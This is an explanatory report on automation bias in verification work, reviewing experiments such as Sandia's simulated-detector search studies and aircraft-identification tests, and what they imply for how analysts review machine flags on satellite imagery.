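# Automation bias and the role of human analysts in machine-assisted verification

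## Machine flags, human review and the two ways reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Much of the early research on it used simulated flight, and later studies covered hospitals, public offices and defence. The bias matters for verification, which means checking whether states or companies keep to an agreement, because verification bodies increasingly let software search their material first. According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, already applies machine learning to satellite images and publications.

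Such software produces machine flags, which are marks, alerts or rankings used to draw a person's attention to an item. An analyst works at a desk, judging images, signals or documents. An inspector visits sites or helps decide which site to visit.

### From a satellite image to an inspection

Before a satellite photographs an industrial site, somebody has chosen which places to photograph and how often. Software then searches the picture for the kinds of object it can recognise, a step that needs no person. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract for this kind of detection, under which the satellite company Maxar supplies a US intelligence agency with automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of taking the picture.

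An analyst then reviews the software's flags and can confirm them, dismiss them, or search the unmarked parts of the image. At the IAEA, imagery analysts check what states have declared, watch known sites for changes and look for undeclared activity (Quevenco, 2016, *Completing the picture*). Their findings go into reports, and later readers may not know that a machine flag prompted a given sentence.

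An inspection does not follow automatically. A leaflet from the IAEA describes a State Evaluation Group for each country, led by a country officer who can initiate actions. The group has to weigh the imagery against everything else the agency knows, most of which comes from the state. When something does not fit, the agency consults the state and takes further action if necessary, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*. Satellite images also help the agency plan inspections and other site visits, where inspectors can find that the suspicious building is a warehouse.

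A flagged image therefore goes to several people who can still change the outcome. If the analyst does not open an unflagged image, no one may review it, and the evaluation group will have no evidence from it and will consider the site only if another source identifies it.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Detection software typically gives each image a score and flags those that score above a threshold. A miss is a target that the software fails to flag, and a false alarm is a flag on something that is not a target. The figures below are invented and describe a set of 100 images, ten of which show a forbidden building.

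| Threshold | Targets flagged | Misses | False alarms | Harmless images left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 4 | 3 | 87 |
| Low | 9 | 1 | 18 | 72 |

Lowering the threshold finds three more buildings but produces fifteen more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time the analysts have for review and how bad missing a building would be, so the threshold is a policy decision even when an engineer sets it.

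The trade-off gets much worse when targets are rare. At the low threshold, the software flags nine targets in ten and one harmless image in five. If the ten buildings are among 10,000 images, the analyst receives nine correct flags and about 2,000 false ones. An analyst who dismissed every flag unread would be right about more than 99 percent of them but would find none of the targets.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

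*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, the machine misses something and the person overlooks it because it was not flagged. In a commission error, the person accepts a false alarm or a wrong recommendation from the machine.

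The distinction is older than current AI. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested both errors on 80 students in a simple flight simulation, where they had to track a target, watch gauges and press buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

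The second group in that experiment did the same task without machine help. Any claim of automation bias needs such a baseline, because an analyst who misses an unflagged building might have missed it anyway. The aid helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But an aid can improve overall accuracy and still cause errors that people would not otherwise make, which is a problem for a verification body if those errors occur in the few cases it exists to find.

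Algorithm aversion, the reverse failing, is rejecting machine advice that is right or relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists among the causes a person's confidence in deciding without advice and a fixed belief that the system's advice is inferior. The measurements do not support treating the two failings as ends of one scale. Nor do they show that a person who resists bad advice must also be prone to resist good advice, or that a person free of one failing has at most a little of the other.

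In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of all trials, made up of 20.8 percent in which the advice was right and only 9.7 percent in which it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 28 percent of the right advice, which is under-reliance, and followed about 61 percent of the wrong advice, which is over-reliance. Explanations and a more detailed display made them follow the AI more often, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

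The two failings occur in different cases, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures them separately. It measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong, and how often people who start out wrong switch when the advice is right. A good score on one measure does not imply a good score on the other, but people can do well on both. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions failed to take up correct help in 3.9 percent of the cases where it was offered, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The second figure rose above 10 percent when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, so a second tool is not automatically a safeguard.

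Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is worse depends on what happens after a person rejects the machine's output. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is worse for health workers, since a worker who rejects correct advice can still fall back on her training and supervisors. Analysts doing verification often have no such fallback. If an analyst dismisses a correct flag on a hidden site, there may be no other way to find it.

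### Why people rely too much

The most useful recent survey is Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. It compares the findings of 35 experimental studies from 2015 to April 2025 without pooling them into one estimate. The studies had 19,774 participants in total, but 9,000 of these came from a single study of aircraft identification, which makes the evidence look somewhat broader than it is. Eleven studies concern healthcare and five concern national security; none tested the staff of a verification body. The most common measure was agreement with wrong AI advice, which captures commission errors much better than omission errors.

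The simplest proposed cause of automation bias is that people tend to put no more thought into a task than it seems to require, and an aid lets them stop early. An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributed much of the problem to people neglecting to monitor a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. Romeo and Conti agree that heavy workload and time pressure worsen the bias, but report that it also appears when people have only one task.

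Habit also contributes to over-reliance. After a long run of correct flags, analysts come to expect that checking will find nothing, and experiments at Sandia National Laboratories found that the errors of an accurate tool are harder to notice. In a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022), reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. Trust in the ordinary sense does not fully explain over-reliance, so asking analysts whether they trust a tool is a poor way to find out how they use it. Skitka's students over-relied on their aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent.

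Rare targets are hard to notice even without machine assistance. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, people missed targets at four times the rate when targets appeared in 1 percent of bags rather than 50 percent. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to its ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The hospital's readers missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 mammograms together. A seeded test image is an item with a known answer, planted like this to measure how often people catch it. The rarity effect has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It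 is not itself automation bias, but an analyst looking at an unflagged picture has both the rarity of targets and the absence of a flag as reasons to expect nothing there.

The last cause is the effort of checking, which differs between the two errors. An analyst can check a flag by looking at one spot in one image, but checking for missed items means searching everything the software passed over, which is the work it was supposed to save. Romeo and Conti regard the effort people put into verification as the most promising place to intervene. In a study of hiring by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, and a warning about possible errors made people check more. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect, which should worry any organisation that relies mainly on an analyst's signature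 as a safeguard.

Expertise gives only limited protection against automation bias. Bond and colleagues (2018), another study in the review, gave 30 physicians heart tracings with automated diagnoses. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85 to 42 percent among specialists in training and from 86 to 27 percent among the other physicians. The older attention review concluded that training could not prevent automation bias. Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about training in the subject itself. They cite a study in which people trained in wound care agreed less often with false advice about wounds.

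Three of the studies Romeo and Conti discuss found no general automation bias. Participants, who included police officers and mental health professionals, accepted advice that matched what they already believed and doubted the rest. Romeo and Conti reply that this leaves out people who say they distrust a machine but follow it anyway, as radiologists did in another experiment. Both patterns may well be real. Selective reliance is more worrying for verification, because analysts usually already have a view of the country whose images they are examining.

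### Who reads first, and what nobody reads

Kahn and colleagues sort the influences on automation bias into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. An analyst's experience is a user-level influence, and the look of a flag is part of the technical design. The organisation decides how much time analysts get and the order in which people and software read the material, which gives four basic workflows.

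In a machine-first workflow, the software reads everything and the analyst sees its flags before forming a view. In experiments with radiologists and cardiologists, summarised by Romeo and Conti, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that this order improved diagnostic accuracy but also made doctors more inclined to follow the AI's advice when it was wrong.

In an independent first reading, the analyst records a judgment before seeing the machine's and may then revise it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this as one of three ways of making people think before accepting advice. Together, the three reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explaining the AI's output did, though participants liked them less. But Cabitza's group found that doctors using this method clung to their first answer when the AI disagreed and became too trusting when it agreed. The method also saves no reading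 time, since a person still has to look at every item.

The machine can instead act as second reader. The person again goes first, but here the human reading is the main one, and the software only checks for things the person may have overlooked. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports that in 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the way for a program meant to serve as second reader of breast scans. A second reader can catch human misses, but it requires a full human reading first.

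Only the fourth workflow removes items from human view by design. The machine handles part of the material alone, for instance by closing every image with a very low score. Analysts cannot override decisions they do not see, so the body learns what it is missing only if someone reviews a sample of the closed images.

A machine-first workflow can turn into this one without anyone deciding it should, when analysts run short of time and open only the flagged images. At the high threshold in the table above, analysts would then never see four of the ten forbidden buildings.

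## Searching images with an imperfect detector: the Sandia safeguards experiments

A verification body can require its analysts to open every image, including those the software leaves unflagged. That rule achieves less if people search unflagged images worse than they would without the software. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, have measured this loss. They had in mind the IAEA's nuclear checks, known as safeguards. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues noted in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2021) that the IAEA had expressed interest in machine learning for reviewing surveillance recordings and public information.

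*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments with a total of 1,435 participants, none recruited as safeguards staff. An earlier paper, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022), gives advice for safeguards based on some of this work and reports an additional test with real photographs.

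### A T among Ls

The researchers recruited people online and paid them two dollars each to look for a letter T in images. Every image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target T had its crossbar exactly in the centre, while the other letters, which the researchers called Ls, had the crossbar off to one side. Each person looked at 120 images, 72 of which contained a target, and said only whether a target was present. They received no feedback on whether they were right.

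In four of the five experiments, some images also had a blue box around one letter. Participants believed that a machine learning tool had drawn the boxes to mark the targets it detected, and they knew it could be wrong. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often the boxes were wrong. They also matched the images so that the wrong boxes did not fall on harder images.

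A false alarm was a box around an L in an image with no target, and a miss was an image with a target but no box. The experiments also included a combined error, in which the box surrounded an L and the real T was left unmarked.

| Experiment | People analysed | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Nothing; there were no boxes |
| 2 | 208 | The tool's accuracy, from 50 to 95 percent |
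| 3 | 587 | The kinds of error the tool made |
| 4 | 303 | Which images the instructions called most important |
| 5 | 300 | Which tool errors the instructions warned about |

Without boxes, people judged 80.2 percent of the images correctly and found about 74 percent of the targets. This unaided baseline is rather low. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people looking for a T among Ls reliably miss 5 to 10 percent of targets. Sandia's participants missed about 26 percent. Some of Sandia's letters were hard to make out against the clouds, and the participants had little reason to try hard.

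### How much a better tool helped

In the second experiment, participants became faster and more accurate as the tool improved. The last column below shows the score someone would get by answering "present" whenever there was a box and "absent" whenever there was none. This score is calculated from the design of the experiment and does not come from the paper.

| Tool accuracy (%) | Participants' accuracy (%) | Score from copying the boxes (%) |
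|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87 | 67 |
| 60 | 88 | 73 |
| 70 | 91 | 80 |
| 80 | 93 | 87 |
| 90 | 96 | 93 |
| 95 | 97 | 97 |

Copying the tool's answers scores higher than the tool itself because of the combined errors, in which the box is on the wrong letter but the image contains a target. "Present" is still the correct answer for those images.

With the worst tool, participants did 20 points better than they would have by copying its answers, but with the best tool they did no better than copying. The best tool left fewer errors to correct, but a person who adds nothing to a 95 percent accurate tool does little to protect against its remaining errors.

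Even a tool that was wrong on half the images seemed to help, since 87 percent is well above the unaided 80 percent. Gastelum and colleagues concluded in 2022 that developers of safeguards tools should aim for reasonable performance rather than hold out for small further gains. But different kinds of people took part in the two experiments, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. The researchers excluded 21 people from the unaided experiment, most of them for clicking at random. For the second experiment they therefore hired only workers with a "master" qualification, which the recruitment website gives to people with a record of good work. Some of the gain from 80 to 87 percent may have come from hiring better workers.

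There were too few master workers for the larger experiments, so the researchers went back to ordinary workers. With a tool that was 70 percent accurate, the groups of ordinary workers averaged between 80 and 91 percent. Matzen and colleagues write that every group with boxes outperformed the unaided group, but the lowest-scoring group with boxes only equalled it when scores are rounded to the nearest percent. No ordinary workers used the 50 or 60 percent tools, so the claim that a very poor tool is better than none depends only on the master workers' results.

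### Noticing the tool's errors

When the boxes were right, participants almost always agreed with them. When the tool was wrong, their performance depended on the kind of error. In the second experiment, people correctly rejected 94 percent of false alarms when the tool was 70 percent accurate, 97 percent when it was 80 percent accurate and 89 percent when it was 90 percent accurate. At those same levels, they found only 66, 67 and 52 percent of the targets the tool missed. They also struggled with combined errors, averaging below 70 percent accuracy at every level of tool accuracy.

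This is because finding a missed target meant searching all ten letters, which took more effort than checking the one boxed letter to reject a false alarm.

The response times show that people failed in different ways. In the third experiment, those who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, which suggests that they did not check the letter in the box. On images with a missed target, right and wrong answers took about the same time, so Matzen and colleagues infer that participants were looking for the missed targets but did not always find them. If so, telling people to spend longer on unflagged images would not be enough to recover everything the tool missed. Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line* reports a similar trade-off between speed and care when people compared inspectors' lists of items.

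Sandia's summaries differ on whether a missing box makes people perform worse than they would unaided, which is the important question for verification. Matzen's 2022 slides, *When Does Seeing Become Believing?*, state that incorrect outputs did not hurt performance in the letter task. The 2021 slides by Gastelum and colleagues report that misses significantly reduced performance at all levels of tool accuracy, and the 2024 paper reports that people using the tool found fewer of the targets it missed than the unaided group did. For master workers with the 80 percent tool, the gap was only 7 percentage points (67 against 74 percent).

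The gap was far larger for ordinary workers. Across the third, fourth and fifth experiments, the groups found between 19 and 51 percent of the missed targets. These workers are closer to the people in the unaided experiment, but the comparison is still uneven because the researchers removed anyone who scored below 60 percent. This rule excluded careless people from the unaided group, whereas someone who blindly copied a 70 percent accurate tool with an even mix of errors would score 80 percent and stay in. The comparison with ordinary workers therefore probably exaggerates the harm, while the comparison with master workers may understate it.

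Many of the ordinary workers may have done little more than copy the tool's answers. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the average scores were 80 to 86 percent with the 70 percent tool, where copying would have scored 80 percent. They were 86 to 89 percent with the 80 percent tool, where copying would have scored 87 percent, and 91 to 94 percent with the 90 percent tool, where copying would have scored 93 percent.

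Participants also differed in how often they accepted the tool's errors, which an average does not show. In the groups that saw only false alarms, each with about 30 people, five participants accepted all or nearly all of them when the tool was 70 percent accurate, and eleven did so when it was 90 percent accurate. Most of the others caught most or all of the false alarms. A verification body that measured only how often its analysts caught errors on average would not know which of them had stopped checking.

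### Does a more accurate tool make its errors harder to notice?

The best-known claim from this research is that people become complacent as a tool improves and overlook the few errors it still makes. The second experiment supports this for false alarms, which participants rejected significantly less often with the 95 percent tool than with the 50 percent tool. But the 95 percent tool produced only two false alarms per person, so accepting just one of them halved that person's score.

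The third experiment was a cleaner test because some groups saw only one kind of error. As the tool's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, people rejected a smaller share of its false alarms (78, 74 and 64 percent), and other groups found a smaller share of the targets it missed (48, 43 and 37 percent). The theory predicts both declines, but the main effect of tool accuracy was not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. The 2022 paper by Gastelum and colleagues presents the decline as a finding replicated in both experiments and does not mention that the effect was not significant.

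The last two experiments produced even messier results. In the fourth, participants rejected more false alarms from the 90 percent tool than from the 80 percent tool. In the fifth, they did worst on false alarms with the least accurate tool. Matzen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary workers were already so poor at noticing errors that their performance had less room to decline.

The mix of errors also mattered in the third experiment, where some groups saw both misses and false alarms in different proportions. When most of the errors were misses, people found 46 percent of the missed targets with the 70 percent tool but only 26 percent with the 90 percent tool, a significant drop. When most were false alarms, the share that people rejected rose from 58 to 89 percent as the tool improved. Complacency therefore seems most likely when a tool is accurate and its few errors are mostly misses,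 so that users see hardly any sign that it can be wrong.

In every group that saw both false alarms and misses, people did better on the false alarms. This difference is much better established than the effect of accuracy.

People's beliefs about the tool were also related to how they used it. At the end of the second experiment, 68 of the 208 participants estimated its accuracy correctly, 98 guessed too low and 42 too high. Among those who used the 50 percent tool, people who overestimated it gave the right answer on 67 percent of the images where it had erred, compared with 85 percent for those whose estimate was correct. This does not show that overestimating the tool caused the errors, since people who miss a tool's mistakes will think it more accurate than it is.

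### Which instructions helped

An obvious way to help people find unmarked targets is to warn them. The fourth and fifth experiments tested six versions of an extra screen of instructions. Three versions told participants which images were most important to get right, and the other three told them which of the tool's errors to look out for. The table shows the percentage of unmarked targets that each group found.

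| What the instructions stressed | 70% tool | 80% tool | 90% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging all images correctly | 28 | 20 | 30 |
| Judging images with a target correctly | 28 | 29 | 35 |
| Judging images without a target correctly | 51 | 36 | 38 |
| Looking out for any tool error | 35 | 35 | 41 |
| Looking out for missed targets | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Looking out for false alarms | 19 | 31 | 38 |

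Participants warned specifically about missed targets found no more of them than participants given other warnings. Surprisingly, the most effective instruction was that images without a target mattered most. Matzen and colleagues explain that an image with no box looks at first like an image with no target, so participants who wanted to get target-free images right examined unboxed images more thoroughly and found targets the tool had missed. Even when they failed to find the target, they searched longer than the other two groups in the fourth experiment.

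The same emphasis failed when it came with a warning about false alarms, which directed attention to the boxes. Participants using the 70 percent tool found only 19 percent of the targets it had missed. This may mean that people need to know where to look more than what the tool gets wrong.

General warnings had some effect. People told to look out for any tool error noticed more false alarms and more misses than people told only to judge all images correctly. But in a breast-screening experiment that Matzen and colleagues cite, a mild warning about relying on the software had little effect.

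For an image analyst, the best instruction would translate to confirming that each unflagged image is empty. The experiments modestly support trying this. The group that received the instruction found significantly more of the targets the detector had missed than the group told to judge all images correctly, but not significantly more than the group told to concentrate on images with a target. Its best result was 51 percent, well below the 74 percent found without the detector.

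### Cooling towers, novices and experts

Most things that safeguards analysts look for take longer to learn to recognise than a centred T, so Gastelum and colleagues ran a version of the task with photographs of real structures. The target was a hyperboloid cooling tower, a broad concrete structure with a narrow waist. Other images showed windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam whose source was out of view. Some participants had no aid, while others saw boxes that were right 80 percent of the time.

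The novices were online workers, and the experts were Sandia specialists in the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps from making nuclear fuel to disposing of it. The paper describes the experts only as "a small number" and calls the comparison a small case study, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

Correct boxes helped both groups, but helped novices more. When the boxes were wrong, novices judged images less accurately than novices with no aid, and both misses and false alarms misled them. Experts did no worse with wrong boxes than with none. They were better at rejecting false alarms than at finding missed towers, but they found about as many of the missed towers as they would have unaided.

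Novices had trouble because checking a box requires knowing what the target looks like. In the letter task, anyone can see at a glance whether the boxed letter is a T. A novice who looks at a boxed smokestack may not be sure whether it counts as a cooling tower, and it is easier to accept the answer the tool seems to provide. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the project's final report by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, supports this explanation with the finding that novices relied on the tool more than experts did for the most challenging images.

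The effect was large enough to show in the overall results. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding the tool made participants less accurate on photographs without a cooling tower, whereas in the letter task it had made them more accurate on images without a target. The paper also notes that what counts as a cooling tower could be subjective.

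Combined errors seemed to do less harm with cooling towers than with letters, according to the 2021 slides by Gastelum and colleagues. The scoring may explain this, because a novice who accepts a box around a smokestack still gets credit for answering "present" if there is a real cooling tower elsewhere in the picture. In actual verification work, the same mistake may send inspectors to the wrong building.

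The experts' result seems to conflict with the study of heart tracings described earlier, in which wrong automated diagnoses halved the accuracy of specialists in training. The reason may be that a fuel-cycle specialist can tell a cooling tower from a smokestack at once, while a difficult heart tracing can leave even a trained reader unsure. If so, expertise protects people from a machine's errors only when it lets them see the right answer for themselves.

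This matters because even experienced safeguards analysts can meet things they don't know. Gastelum and colleagues expect them to assess unfamiliar technology or equipment sometimes, and think they may then make decisions more like novices. They recommend different tools for users with different levels of experience. That advice would be hard to apply to a hidden facility, because nobody knows beforehand whether the analyst will recognise its equipment. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) more practically recommends testing a tool's effects in the setting where people will use it, especially if the targets are vague or poorly defined.

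### When the aid finds more targets than it costs

A tool helps people find the targets it flags and may make them worse at finding the others. A simple formula shows which effect is larger. Let h be the share of targets that the tool flags, a the share of those correct flags that people accept, and m the share of the tool's misses that people find for themselves. The share of all targets that people find with the tool is then:

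Detection = h·a + (1 − h)·m

The product h·a is the share of targets that people find because the tool flagged them, and (1 − h)·m is the share they find without a flag. A target counts as flagged only if the tool's box is on it.

Sandia's participants accepted almost every correct box, so a = 0.98 is realistic. The value m = 0.50 is illustrative and lies within the range of 0.19 to 0.67 in the results above. If the tool flags 80 percent of the targets, detection is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.88, which is better than the unaided rate of 0.74. If the tool flags only 30 percent, detection is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 0.64, and people would do better without the tool.

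The two effects balance when h = (unaided rate − m) / (a − m). Here that is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, so the tool helps only if it flags more than half of the targets. The break-even point depends heavily on m, as the table shows.

| Share of misses that people find (m) | Break-even h | Detection if h = 0.8 | Detection if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
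| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the top row, people search unflagged images as well as they would with no tool, as Sandia's experts appeared to do. Any tool that flags some targets then improves their results. The next row uses the figure for master workers with the 80 percent tool. It suggests why the tool that was wrong on half the images could still help, since that tool put a box on 32 of the 72 targets, an h of 0.44. In the bottom row, people search unflagged images badly, and even a tool that finds 60 percent of the targets does more harm than good.

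The formula assumes that analysts without the tool would search every image, which is often unrealistic. If they had time for only 40 percent of the images, they would find 0.4 × 0.74, or about 30 percent of the targets. If the tool searched every image and analysts looked only at its flags, they would find 78 percent with h at 0.8. Even with h at 0.3, they would find 29 percent, nearly as many as without the tool. For an agency with far more images than its analysts can search, the case for using a tool is much stronger than the break-even point suggests.

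### When a state hides things from the tool

A verification body would normally estimate h by running the tool on images whose contents it knows, which show sites that somebody has already found. But a state with something to hide can put it under an ordinary roof or build it so that it does not resemble the software's training examples.

Suppose the tool flags 80 percent of ordinary sites but only 30 percent of those a state has disguised, and that one site in ten is disguised. The tool's overall h is then 0.75, above the break-even point of 0.5. With m at 0.50, the tool raises detection of ordinary sites from 0.74 to 0.88 but lowers detection of disguised ones from 0.74 to 0.64. Average detection improves even though the body has become worse at finding the sites that matter most.

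The tool's good record on ordinary sites may add to the problem. If people search less carefully when a tool is usually right, analysts will also search the disguised sites less carefully, and m will fall there too.

This example assumes that the disguise fools the software but not a person. Suppose instead that it fools both, so that unaided analysts would find only 40 percent of the disguised sites, and analysts with the tool would find 27 percent of those it leaves unflagged. The break-even point then falls to about 18 percent, and a tool that flags 30 percent of these sites raises detection from 40 to 48 percent. The greatest danger therefore comes from concealment designed specifically to defeat the software, and a state has more reason to attempt such concealment once it knows that software searches the images first.

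The Sandia researchers did not test either kind of concealment. They chose where the errors fell, so the errors had no pattern for an opponent to exploit. The errors of real software can have such a pattern, which is partly why Matzen and colleagues used simulated boxes.

### Accepting false alarms to avoid misses

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers of safeguards tools to lower the threshold and accept the extra false alarms. They argue that people can correct a false alarm more easily than a miss, and that overlooking a relevant target is the more serious failure in safeguards. They also expect the normal workflow to remove false alarms, because an analyst who is unsure about a flag will pass it to a senior colleague or a specialist. This consultation, which a missed target would not prompt, may also teach the analyst something.

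The third experiment offers some more support. With the 90 percent tool, people found 26 percent of the targets the tool missed when one error in three was a false alarm, and 44 percent when two in three were. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The share of false alarms that people rejected also rose, from 50 to 89 percent, and this increase was significant. Participants also spent longer on images with missed targets when false alarms were more common. False alarms may keep people alert because they are easy to spot and remind users that the tool can be wrong.

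In the previous section's invented example, the high threshold flagged six targets in ten and the low one flagged nine. If a is 0.98 and m is 0.50, then by the formula, lowering the threshold would raise detection from 0.79 to 0.93.

The main objection is that a would not stay at 0.98. If nearly every flag is false, analysts may start to dismiss flags without looking, including correct ones. The lower threshold would lose its whole advantage in this example if the extra false alarms reduced a to 0.82, meaning that analysts rejected about 18 percent of correct flags instead of 2 percent.

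There is evidence that false alarms can do this kind of damage. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people performed a tracking task while using automated alerts to monitor a system. They did worse with automation prone to false alarms than with automation prone to misses. Checking every alert slowed them down, and they made more errors even when the alerts were accurate. When the automation tended to miss things, they relied on it less and watched the raw data themselves.

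Gastelum and colleagues accept the objection in principle. They do not want so many false alarms that users begin to ignore the tool, but they do not say how many that would be. The letter experiments cannot be used to estimate the number because targets were common in them. Targets appeared in 60 percent of the images, so even the 50 percent tool in the second experiment put 44 percent of its boxes on real targets. In the previous section's example of ten forbidden buildings among 10,000 images, fewer than one flag in 200 is correct at the low threshold. Passing doubtful flags to senior colleagues would then leave them with the same large number of false alarms.

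The advice is therefore sound when a tool's flags are easy to judge and few enough to check. When targets are rare, a verification body would have to measure how often its own analysts still accept correct flags as it lowers the threshold.

A lower threshold also does little to help find a target that the software cannot recognise at all. Such a target scores close to zero, and a threshold low enough to flag it would flag almost everything else. Its h is effectively zero, so the chance of finding it is m, the rate at which analysts find targets in images with no flag.

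## Identifying aircraft with machine advice: cadets and the public

Most of the people in Sandia's experiments were online workers with no training in the work the tool was meant to support. Two experiments on identifying aircraft allow a comparison between ordinary people and future army officers. They also test advice in the form of a verdict that people could accept or reject, whereas Sandia's boxes showed people where to look.

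*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first experiment, which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries. This is the large aircraft study in Romeo and Conti's review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote both papers, also led the 2024 brief on automation bias described earlier.

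### Three features and a second opinion

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed three features that distinguished the two: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave feedback on each answer.

In the next ten rounds, participants had only ten or seven seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. Enough of each feature was visible in the five easier rounds to work out the answer, but in the five harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice themselves.

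After each answer, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

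The advice was randomly right or wrong, with equal probability, for both the "extensively tested" AI and the one still in testing.

Both experiments therefore used an independent first reading, and the results may not apply to a machine-first workflow.

### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about programming, use of AI applications and exposure to the subject. They expected people with no background to be wary of AI advice, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with the most to fall between the two. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

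The results roughly matched the predicted pattern. When the adviser was an AI, people with the lowest background scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. The drop among the highest scorers is based on rather few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

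A bigger difficulty is that Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers whether the advice was right or wrong, so the peak shows that people with some background in AI deferred more often, but not that they deferred too much. A further analysis comes closer to measuring good judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people who are unsure of a task judge when to defer.

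People's skill at the task also affected how often they deferred. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing can reasonably defer to an adviser said to have passed extensive tests, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

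The description of the adviser also mattered to people whose trust in AI was above the median, who changed their answers noticeably more often when the AI had supposedly passed extensive testing. It made little difference to those below the median. Publishing a tool's test results may therefore do little to win over a verification body's sceptical analysts.

### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They predicted that cadets might either rely on AI too much, because quick decisions are an advantage in modern warfare and machines are expected to be accurate, or rely on it less than the public, because West Point teaches them about the limits of such systems. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to reject correct advice less often.

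They tested these predictions on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected correct advice, contrary to the prediction that cadets would reject it less often. Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

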